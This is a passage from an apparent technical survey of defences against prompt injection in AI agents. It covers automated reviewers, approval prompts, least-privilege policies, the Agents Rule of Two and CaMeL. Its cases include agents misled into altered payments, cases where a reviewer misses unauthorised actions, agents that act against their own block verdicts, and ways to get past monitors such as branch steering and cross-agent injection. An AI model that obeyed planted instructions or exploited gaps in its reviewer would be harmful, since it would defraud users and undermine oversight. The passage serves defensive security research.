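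Appeals to authority or urgency may even make an attack less likely to succeed. *AgentPhishing* (2026) analyses 180 deceptive emails sent to AI agents and finds that agents missed the deception slightly less often when an email made such an appeal. The correlations are weak, at about −0.15 and −0.20, and don't show what caused the difference. *ClawSafety* (2026) finds that planted requests succeed far more often when they extend a task already under way than when they ask for something new, which agrees with the results for near targets. This suggests that designers should worry less about emails that claim authority or urgency and more about emails whose requests fit the agent's current task.

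### Bad judgement and bad facts

An agent can go wrong by judging badly or by judging well from false facts. We can tell which happened by asking what a careful assistant would have done with the same information, with each item attributed to the source the agent believed it came from. If the careful assistant would have refused, the agent judged badly, but if the assistant would have done the same thing, the facts were false.

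By this test, paying 51 was a bad judgement, because the user asked for the usual amount and a note from an outsider gives no good reason to change it. The submission requested in the restructuring email was also a bad judgement, since that email was the only evidence that anyone had authorised it. The forged maintainer's comment is different, because anyone who believed a maintainer had written it would have applied the fix, as the programmer had asked.

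The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. In agent data injection, the tool returned the correct sender and the model misread it, so someone could also call that a failure of the model. But the error was in reading rather than judgement, so teaching the model to be more suspicious of requests wouldn't necessarily correct it.

| What went wrong | Example | What fits | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
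| The agent accepted an altered detail | 51 instead of 50 | training on small deviations; comparing the call with the user's request | requests that don't state the detail |
| The agent accepted a claim of permission | the restructuring email | taking permission only from the user or a separate record of approvals | wrong or outdated records |
| The agent misread who said something | the forged maintainer's comment | a program that reads senders and recipients directly from the tool | false content from a genuine sender |
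| A genuine source said something false | a bill sent from the supplier's hacked mailbox | checking against an independent record | facts that nobody has recorded |

Training a model to resist attacks seems to protect it mainly against the kind it was trained on. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which had such training, followed 3.2% of fixed targets but 36.7% of incorrect near targets on the language tasks. *LocalAlign* (2026), an earlier paper from the group that built NTBench, proposes training on planted instructions whose results differ only slightly from the correct answer, with more weight on the hardest examples. It reports better resistance to several kinds of attack, including kinds absent from the training, without making the model less useful or slower to run.

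A separate check can also compare the proposed action with the request. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) reports a test in which an operator named a file, contract.txt, but a tool description had been tampered with to make the agent use a different one. Without protection, the substitution worked in nine of nine trials on one model, eight of nine on a second and none on a third. Comparing the requested file name with the one the agent proposed to use blocked the substitution. When the request didn't name a file, the check had nothing to compare, so it gave no protection. The check has the same weakness when a request refers to "the amount I usually pay for Spotify", because it would first have to work out the amount from the payment history, where an outsider may have planted text.

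A more promising way to guard against false facts is to take the important facts from a source the model doesn't have to interpret. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) does this for destinations. Its program reads tool results before they are turned into text for the model and makes a list of the values found in dedicated fields, such as an email's sender or a payment's recipient. Broadly, the agent may then send something only to a destination that the user named or that is on this list. An address that a stranger writes in the body of an email isn't added to the list, however convincing the email is.

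With the defence, no attack redirected an action to the attacker's destination across 2,847 combinations of task and ordinary injection. Without it, the average success rate was 30.5%. The agents completed 52% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 54% without it. But Lim and colleagues used small models, and they cite agent data injection without reporting a test against it. Their program should stop money from going to a forged address, but it checks where an action goes and not what it contains, so a payment of 51 instead of 50 to the right account would pass.

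Permission can come from a separate record in the same way. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, a fixed program allows a high-impact change only if a trusted record shows that it was approved. An email claiming approval does not change that record. However, if an entry is outdated or was filled in incorrectly, the program can allow the wrong change.

None of this helps if the supplier's own mailbox has been hacked. The bill then comes from the real address and the model reads the sender field correctly, but the account number is false. *SPILLWAY* includes a rule that removes claims in outside text that a payee's account has changed, but it would also remove a genuine notice that matched the rule. The office assistant's user would do better to compare the account number with the one she paid last time and, if it is different, call the supplier on a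 phone number she already had.

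## Who applies the check: the agent, an automated reviewer or a person

Calling the supplier works because the user can learn something the assistant can't. How well a check works therefore depends partly on who applies it. The agent can judge its own next step, a second model can review each tool call, or a person can answer an approval prompt. These reviewers have different information, so an attacker has to mislead them in different ways.

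| Who decides | Information available | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | the user's request, the developer's rules and everything the agent has read | the stranger's email is part of what the agent has read |
| An automated reviewer | whatever the developer passes to it, such as the user's messages and the proposed calls | a harmful call fits the request, or its text doesn't show what it will do |
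| A person | the approval prompt, and what she knows about her own work | the prompt leaves out the important detail, or she has stopped reading prompts |

### The agent's own judgement

The office assistant's deletion rule relies on the agent to recognise a deletion and ask about it. The agent has more information about the task than a user looking at a prompt, but some of that information comes from strangers.

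Models differ greatly in how well they resist planted text on their own. Trajectory Labs, which ran the evaluation where no attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode, also tested the models with no reviewer, trying 72 attack scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic, which commissioned the work, these attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its latest models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a single attempt against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker who could make 100 attempts and adapt them succeeded 5% to 6% of the time.

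Developers can try to lower these rates by training agents to recognise danger, but recognition only helps if it affects what the agent does. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in three open-weight models, whose internal numbers researchers can read and change: Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

Chen and colleagues gave each model a simulated workspace with a user's task, a list of facts and some tools. They presented every scenario in two forms. In the first, the model judged a proposed tool call by answering ALLOW or BLOCK. In the second, it chose the next call from a list that included the same one. In the main test cases, the call would have worked but violated a policy stated in the scenario, such as a rule about who may receive certain data.

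To measure how strongly a model preferred the forbidden call, the researchers calculated

m = ℓ(forbidden call) − log(the sum of exp ℓ(a) over all alternatives a),

where ℓ is the average log probability, per token, that the model gives to writing out a call. A higher m means a stronger preference for the forbidden call.

Qwen correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred to make it in 16 of 60 test scenarios. Mistral did this in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

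One possible explanation is that a model no longer represents the danger by the time it chooses an action. To test this, Chen and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal state. They trained it while the models were judging calls, then applied it unchanged while the models were choosing calls, in kinds of scenario absent from the probe's training data. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random forbidden case as more dangerous than a random permitted one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

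The scores were 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. They are somewhat inflated because they come from each model's best-performing layer, but they show that much of the information was still there.

The researchers then tested whether it had any influence. They found a direction in each model's internal state that reliably shifted its verdict towards BLOCK, and pushed the model in that direction while it was choosing an action. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in a direction derived from the choice of action. The push towards BLOCK had only 2.1% as much effect on the choice as the comparison push in Qwen, 3.6% in Gemma and 1.0% in Mistral.

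Chen and colleagues got much better results with a written verdict. Adding a BLOCK verdict to the input strongly shifted all three models' preferences. A developer could therefore gain more from putting a warning in the agent's input than from training the agent further to spot danger, although a harness that refuses to run the call doesn't depend on the agent's preferences.

The study is limited because it scored preferences among listed calls, and no model ran a tool. The tasks were simulated, there was no attacker, and the models are much weaker than current leading ones. Gemma's 60 out of 60 may also partly reflect the scoring method, if the forbidden call was simply the most likely text to follow the user's request. The results don't show how often a commercial agent takes actions it would judge forbidden, but they give developers a reason to test what an agent does as well as whether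 it answers correctly when asked if an action is safe.

### What Claude Code's reviewer receives

When a separate reviewer applies the check, the agent doesn't have to act on its own judgement, because the harness enforces the reviewer's verdict. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Its reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results.

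Anthropic also withholds from the reviewer everything the agent writes about its own actions. If the reviewer could read this text, it might believe an agent's claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file definitely belonged to the agent. If a stranger's email has misled the agent, the reviewer could pick up the same error from the agent's explanation.

Anthropic compared this design with two others. Giving the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and contains more of the agent's framing. A reviewer given only the tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

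A different component scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. A successful attack normally has to get past this scan, mislead the agent and produce a call that the reviewer accepts. But these obstacles aren't fully independent, since text that resembles ordinary work may get past all three.

The reviewer also relies on the user's messages to reflect her own wishes. Anthropic acknowledges that a check based on her intent will not catch a harmful request that an outsider has tricked her into typing herself.

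### How often the reviewer errs

Anthropic published three error rates for auto mode in March 2026. The last column of the table adds a 95% confidence interval for each rate, which reflects uncertainty from chance alone.

| Test cases | Number | Type of error | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | blocked a harmless call | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
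| real overeager actions | 52 | allowed a dangerous call | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| artificial attempts to send out data | 1,000 | allowed a dangerous call | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The middle range is wide because 17% of 52 is only about nine misses. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval for the reviewer's miss rate runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. If an agent attempted 100 similar actions, the reviewer could therefore miss about 9 to 30 of them on average.

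The interval doesn't cover errors in how Anthropic chose the cases. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. The 1,000 attempts to send out data are artificial. Many are disguised, but real attackers may use other disguises.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found far worse results. The user's goal was clear, but the request left open which systems the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. Among 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

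Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which skip the reviewer. Agents often edited a file to do what they would otherwise have done with a command. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks and don't claim to contradict that figure. Both figures can be right, since most of the misses Anthropic examined also came from misreading what the user had authorised, and Ji and colleagues tested only requests that make such errors likely. A company whose staff write vague requests should expect a miss rate above 17%, towards the higher figure.

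Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the project, such as whether a repository is public. It did so after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Among attacks that Apollo had kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic.

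Zero successes in 720 attempts against each Claude model is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the average success rate without it was already 0.09%, or about two successes across three models. The same evaluation's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence for reviewers. OpenAI's own automated reviewer reduced successful attacks by 69%, from about 137 in 720 to about 42. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

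### When the text of a call doesn't show its effect

A programmer asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes a standard command, which runs instructions stored in the project. In one project those instructions delete temporary files, and in another they delete the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command cannot tell which will happen.

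Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a test from such cases, with 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request, files and command, except that the tool does only what it should. They also built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project without network access and records what happens. A reviewing model then gets a short report of the effects. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

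| Who reviewed the commands | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 71.6% | none |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with a different reviewing model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer, with the full conversation but no report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| the same reviewer, with a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| the same reviewer, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

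Making the reviewer stricter wouldn't solve the problem. Without a report, Caper's reviewer prevented most of the harm only by blocking most of the harmless commands too. When it was given predicted effects, it prevented even more harm but was just as bad at recognising safe commands. When it was given observed effects, it let through less harm and blocked fewer harmless commands.

The figures for auto mode come from tests that used its rules and design but had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, make the judgements, so they aren't error rates for the product Anthropic sells. The harm in the dangerous tasks was also deliberately hidden. On a broader benchmark of 682 programming tasks, which included planted instructions and honest mistakes, the harm rate fell from 19.7% without a reviewer to 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

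Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes and lets it undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 35.3% of all runs ended in harm. This result favours a separate reviewer, but the comparison isn't clean because the agent judged the changes after the command had finished, whereas Caper's reviewer judged them before the system kept them.

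Running commands in advance adds little time or expense. Caper's approvals took about three seconds, about as long as the same reviewer's approvals without a report. But no attacker in either benchmark tried to defeat Caper, for example with a program that does nothing harmful during the trial and causes damage later.

Trial runs would also help the office assistant less than they help a programmer. A trial payment would show which account receives the money, which is already specified in the call, but not whether that account belongs to the supplier. The assistant also can't take back a trial email after sending it to a real client.

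### The person

A user may know who the supplier is and whether she agreed to a new account. If she reads the question, she might catch payments that neither the agent nor an automated reviewer can judge.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. Someone who reads every prompt carefully should also approve 97% if 97% of the actions are fine, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, but a plan gives them more reasons to object, including disagreement about how to write the code.

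Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. Partway through a programming session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring, and no dangerous command ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewer.

Testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Testers became less careful as they answered more prompts, while the reviewer's block rate stayed the same. The published totals also show how many commands both blocked.

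| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. Asking them to confirm everything the reviewer had approved would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a second check adds little if the people applying it have stopped paying attention.

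The test environment may have made them careless. People did much better in a smaller experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants who had to approve actions during the task allowed 96 of the 238 actions that went too far (40.3%). They refused about 60%, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so neither figure is a general rate for human reviewers.

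Some participants in the same experiment were asked to write their own permission rules. Letting users decide in advance may reduce interruptions, but in the first 94 usable submissions, these participants blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they came up.

Anthropic's data from real use also favours its reviewer. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

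### Why people stop reading prompts

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that automatically approves certain commands. Most of these rules covered programs that can run any code, so they were nearly as broad as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

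*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports from users and finds that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it allows everything the script does. Users who get many prompts like this have good reason to stop trying to evaluate them.

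Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest other reasons, including habit and pressure to deliver work. A system that learns from past approvals can therefore mistake them for the user's preferences. If a tired user has approved fifty network requests without reading them, such a system may stop asking her about network requests.

According to Anthropic, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch the agent's overall direction instead of judging every step. That may let them stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong part of a program, but a single web request can leak a secret before anyone can interrupt.

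Companies have mostly responded by replacing the person with a model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an automated reviewer that users could barely control. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Claude Code still goes back to asking a person for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace a person's review of sensitive operations.

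### Dangerous commands and actions that look safe

The tester study is good evidence that a model catches obviously dangerous commands more reliably than a distracted person, but much weaker evidence about attacks. A tester who approves a clearly dangerous command probably hasn't read it, so reading more carefully would help. But a user may read every word of a prompt and still approve a payment to the stranger's account, because the prompt doesn't show whose account it is.

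Automated reviewers can have the same difficulty. Auto mode's reviewer performs steadily in long sessions because it doesn't get fatigued, but it can still lack information it needs, such as the supplier's real account number. Its large lead over people might therefore shrink or disappear for harmful actions that look safe.

An average over a fixed set of commands also doesn't show which ones the reviewer misses, and an attacker may need only one gap. A reviewer that blocks 90% of harmful commands might miss each kind one time in ten, or it might block nine kinds out of ten and always miss the tenth. In the second case, an attacker who finds the tenth kind gets past the reviewer every time. Anthropic doesn't report how its 89% rate varied between commands, so it could fit either pattern.

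A better test would let the attacker choose actions after studying the reviewer. Apollo's work came closest, since it deliberately looked for attacks that the reviewer missed. A miss rate of 7% remained after Anthropic had made improvements. But Apollo tested programming sessions, so that rate may not apply to an office assistant that pays bills. A reviewer can do much worse when harmful and harmless commands look identical, as Wu and colleagues' hidden tools show.

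Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmations, but wants more independent evidence that it stops prompt injection. His example is a software package whose setup instructions include running a helper program that secretly sends out data. Running a helper program is a normal part of installing software, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could reliably catch this one. Caper's trial runs might reveal the attempted connection, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether a setup program had a good reason to connect to that server.

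### What an approval prompt should show

A user can catch what a model can't only if the prompt gives her the facts that determine whether the action is harmful. For a payment, these are the bill being paid, the receiving account, the amount, and the source of each detail. The following two prompts are for the same payment to the supplier.

| | A prompt that doesn't help | A prompt that does |
|---|---|---|
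| Object | "Schedule a payment?" | the March bill for printer paper |
| Recipient | the supplier's name | the supplier's name and the full account number, marked as different from the one she paid last time |
| Amount | "the amount due" | $400, next to last month's $380 |
| Origin | nothing | the account number comes from an email that arrived today from an address she has never written to |
| Ways to undo it | nothing | she can cancel until five o'clock |

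Only the second prompt gives her a reason to call the supplier. The origin is especially useful because it can be the only detail that looks suspicious, as it is here, where the account number has the correct format. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself.

The last row follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. This would help her decide how carefully to consider a question, but it shouldn't reassure her about disclosures, which she can't take back.

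The harness should fill in these details from the actual call and from records such as the bank's payment history. If the agent writes the description and a stranger has misled it, it may repeat the stranger's account of the payment. In the attacks with forged facts described earlier, some approval requests left out the important detail or repeated the false one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can independently see what the agent is doing.

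Researchers have deceived both automated reviewers and human approvers in published tests. The action that runs can also differ from the one a person approved, so the user's approval should apply only to the details she saw. If the account number or amount changes after she approves, the harness should discard her approval and ask again.

Confirmation prompts for other actions need different details. OpenAI advises users to check what information an agent will share before they confirm. They can do this only if the prompt includes the message, the attachments and the recipient's full address. When an agent is about to change files, a list of what it will delete or overwrite is more useful than a command. An office worker can recognise the name of her contracts folder, but Anthropic argues that a non-technical user shouldn't have to interpret the command that would delete it.

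A longer prompt takes longer to read, and a user who gets fifteen in a morning may treat them like any other prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites older research in which people accepted consent dialogs because they looked familiar. The assistant's developer could avoid this by showing the full payment prompt only when an account is new or has changed, and saying so in the first line. The user might then see it only a few times a year. For a new supplier, there is no earlier payment to check the account against, so even a good prompt can only tell her to verify it some other way.

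## Limits that do not depend on recognising danger

Even a good approval prompt relies on the user to notice the changed account number. Other measures work even if nobody notices the attack. In terms of the sets defined earlier, a developer can remove actions from A by cutting the agent's permissions, or from R by keeping planted text away from the decision to act. She can also allow an action but limit the harm it does.

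### Permissions for one task

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions that its current task requires. The office assistant has seven tools but needs only one to summarise the new mail each morning. If the harness gives it only that tool for the task, a stranger's email can still distort the summary but can't lead to a payment.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. For example, the same bank credential lets the assistant make a $40 payment or a $40,000 one.

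Few people narrow permissions by hand. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its tools, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to Model Context Protocol.

A system called Progent automates the choice by generating a policy from the user's request and enforcing it on later tool calls, according to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026). The policy can restrict arguments as well as tools. For a request to pay the paper supplier, it might allow payments only to that supplier and only up to $500. The policy can become narrower during a task without approval, but not broader, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026).

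In Progent's own results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent completed 76.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 79.4% without Progent. When attacks were present, its completion rate for the user's tasks rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because fewer attacks diverted it.

This kind of policy is well suited to AgentDojo because many of the benchmark's attack goals have nothing to do with the user's task. Progent would have more trouble with an attack that raises a payment from 50 to 51, since the task needs the payment tool and both amounts are under the limit. Broad requests are also difficult to restrict. An assistant asked to deal with the morning's mail may have to send, pay and share, so its policy would have to allow almost everything.

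### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) considers an assistant that reads new mail from anyone, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. The rule, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, is that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
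- it changes state or communicates externally

This resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property includes changing things as well as sending data out, so it also covers payments and deletions.

The office assistant has all three properties. Its developer could split the work into separate sessions.

| Session | Reads outside text | Reaches private data or accounts | Changes things or contacts outsiders |
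|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the mail and draft replies | yes | yes | no |
| Pay bills that the user enters herself | no | yes | yes |
| Research on the web while logged out | yes | no | yes |

In the first session, a stranger's email can influence the assistant, but the assistant can't send anything to the stranger, provided that it can't open links and its drafts don't load images. Both can carry data out. In the second session, the assistant can access the bank but reads nothing a stranger wrote.

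The user now has to carry information between sessions. If she copies the stranger's account number from the summary into the payment session, the split doesn't protect her. Shared memory would also undermine the split, even if she copied nothing, because a note planted in the first session could influence the second.

The rule's text claims only that following it avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection. The accompanying diagram labels any two properties "safe", which is too strong, because a research agent without private data could still post something embarrassing in public.

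When a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should work under supervision, for example with human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. For those tasks, the rule again depends on approval prompts.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Instead of treating a session as a whole, taint tracking marks each piece of data with its origin and restricts what the agent may use it for. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes the data's confidentiality, or how sensitive it is, from its integrity, or how trustworthy it is. Confidentiality determines who may receive the data, and integrity determines what actions it may influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes more generally that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content.

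Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), combines taint tracking with a plan that outside text can't change. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. To see how they would work in the office assistant, suppose the user asks it to pay this month's bill from her paper supplier and send the supplier the signed contract.

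1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no mail. It writes a short program that finds the bill, extracts the amount and account number, schedules the payment, finds the contract and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line. It stores the mail in a variable without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the mail and returns the amount and the account number. Planted text can make it return wrong values, but can't make it call a tool.
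4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from several others keeps track of all their origins.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a small function that inspects the arguments and their origins, then allows or denies the call.

If the stranger's email contains a request to share the contracts folder, the assistant does not share it, because the program contains no step that shares a folder. CaMeL has removed this action from R without anyone having to recognise the email as an attack.

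The stranger can still try to change the values in the planned steps. The next table shows how one possible set of policies would treat them.

| Value | Origin | What the policy tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| recipient of the contract | the user's contacts | did the user choose this person? | allow |
| the contract | the user's files | may this recipient read it? | allow, because the user asked to send it |
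| account number | an email | is it already saved for this supplier? | deny if it isn't |
| amount | an email | may outside text set an amount? | the developer has to decide |

The last row is the difficult one. One sample policy from Nikolaou and colleagues prohibits any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data, so the assistant couldn't pay any bill that arrived by email. If the developer relaxes the policy to cover only the recipient, the assistant can pay bills again, but it may pay a false amount.

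Outside data can also influence which of several planned steps runs. If the program pays bills under $500 and asks before paying larger ones, it will pay a false bill for $499 without asking. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and notes that CaMeL permits it, since both branches were in the plan from the start.

CaMeL normally detects a policy violation only when it reaches the offending call, by which time it may have done a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a check of the whole program before it runs. The check can verify, for example, that an approval step comes before every payment. If the program fails the check, the planning model gets a description of the problem and can fix it. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

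This design doesn't suit the user's original request to deal with the morning's mail, because the planning model can't know whether to pay, reply or share before anyone has read the messages. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, see this as the main drawback of separating the plan from outside text. Letting the planning model read the messages would make the assistant more useful but would also let strangers influence the plan again.

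### What CaMeL prevents and costs in tests

Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its original evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests found a larger drop in task completion. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with two models and four standard kinds of attack.

| | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Attacks that succeeded: CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence | Ordinary tasks completed: CaMeL |
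|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 0% | 57.6% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0% | 59.8% | 37.0% |

CaMeL was also slow. With Gemini, a task took 165 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for the undefended agent.

In newer results published in October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one agent handing out the work, and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL. GPT-4.1 improved most, from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might.

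On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks for groups of agents, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem to be better at planning without seeing the data, though the trend wasn't completely regular.

Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants that contained planted text. The coordinating agent put a summary of the database into its instruction to a third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so it also sent the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules correctly, but the record of where the text came from was lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this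 by passing instructions and data between agents separately. After that change, no attack succeeded, but the share of completed tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points.

All of these agents ran without policies on data, so the results reflect only the fixed plan. AgentDojo may be too easy to show what the policies add. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks with every model tested, even with its policies turned off.

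Policies matter more when the attacker changes a value. In the tests of forged facts described earlier, only strict data tracking stopped every attack, and it more than halved the number of completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) likewise found that designers have to soften their rules for some kinds of task, and it reports gaps in CaMeL's own defences. The guarantee also depends on someone writing a correct policy for each tool, which is manageable for the office assistant's seven tools but much harder for a user who keeps installing new ones.

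### Wrong content in a permitted flow

Policies often restrict where data may go, because a list of approved recipients is easy to write and check. But an approved recipient can still receive data it should not have. Singh and Srinivasa tested this with a programming agent whose tasks included uploading a status report to an approved service. Planted text contained an instruction to send a secret to the same service.

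Singh and Srinivasa first ran the agent in a sandbox with no network access. No attack did any harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in a small set of tasks and 12 of 24 in a larger one, because it couldn't upload anything. They then let a program outside the sandbox deliver requests to the approved service. This restored the uploads but also delivered the secrets. They conclude that approving a destination does not amount to approving the data sent there.

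The next version compared each outgoing message with the lines of sensitive files and blocked exact copies. The agent could again complete all its ordinary tasks, but two attacks succeeded by sending a secret in a slightly different form.

A stricter rule specified exactly what the report could contain. In a small test, it blocked both attacks but also two harmless reports with different formatting. When the rule ignored formatting differences, it allowed both harmless reports and still blocked both attacks. These last results come from only 16 runs, and the whole study used one model, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

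A developer can specify the contents of a status report because its form is predictable, but the form of the office assistant's replies isn't. For example, the supplier should receive the contract but not the user's notes about how much more she would pay. A policy on who may receive messages can't separate the two, and a policy on who may read each piece of data can do so only if the notes and the contract have different labels.

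Qu and colleagues try to define everything that a secure agent would have to get right. Their proposal, intent-to-execution integrity, combines four properties.

| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | every action comes from an instruction by the user | the assistant shares a folder because an email asked it to |
| Data flow integrity | data goes only where its origin and sensitivity allow | a report to a colleague includes a password |
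| Judgement integrity | irrelevant text doesn't change a decision | flattering text in one quote makes the assistant recommend that supplier |
| Tool integrity | tools do only what their descriptions say | an image tool secretly copies files |

CaMeL is credited with fully enforcing instruction and data flow integrity, and Progent with partly protecting instructions. Progent can also enforce fixed limits on arguments, but it doesn't track data from one tool to the next. Neither system protects judgement or guards against a tool that gives false information.

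Qu and colleagues define judgement integrity mathematically. If J(q, d) is the agent's decision for a request q after it reads data d, then

J(q, d + δ) = J(q, d)

for any added text δ that doesn't change the correct answer. This is hard to enforce because the agent has to read the data in order to decide. It can't choose between two quotes without reading them.

The researchers argue that if all four properties hold, every part of the process is protected. That seems too strong when the attack relies on false facts. If the false bill comes from the supplier's hacked mailbox, all four properties can hold and the money can still go to the attacker, unless a policy specifically prohibits accepting new account numbers from email.

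### Checks where information leaves

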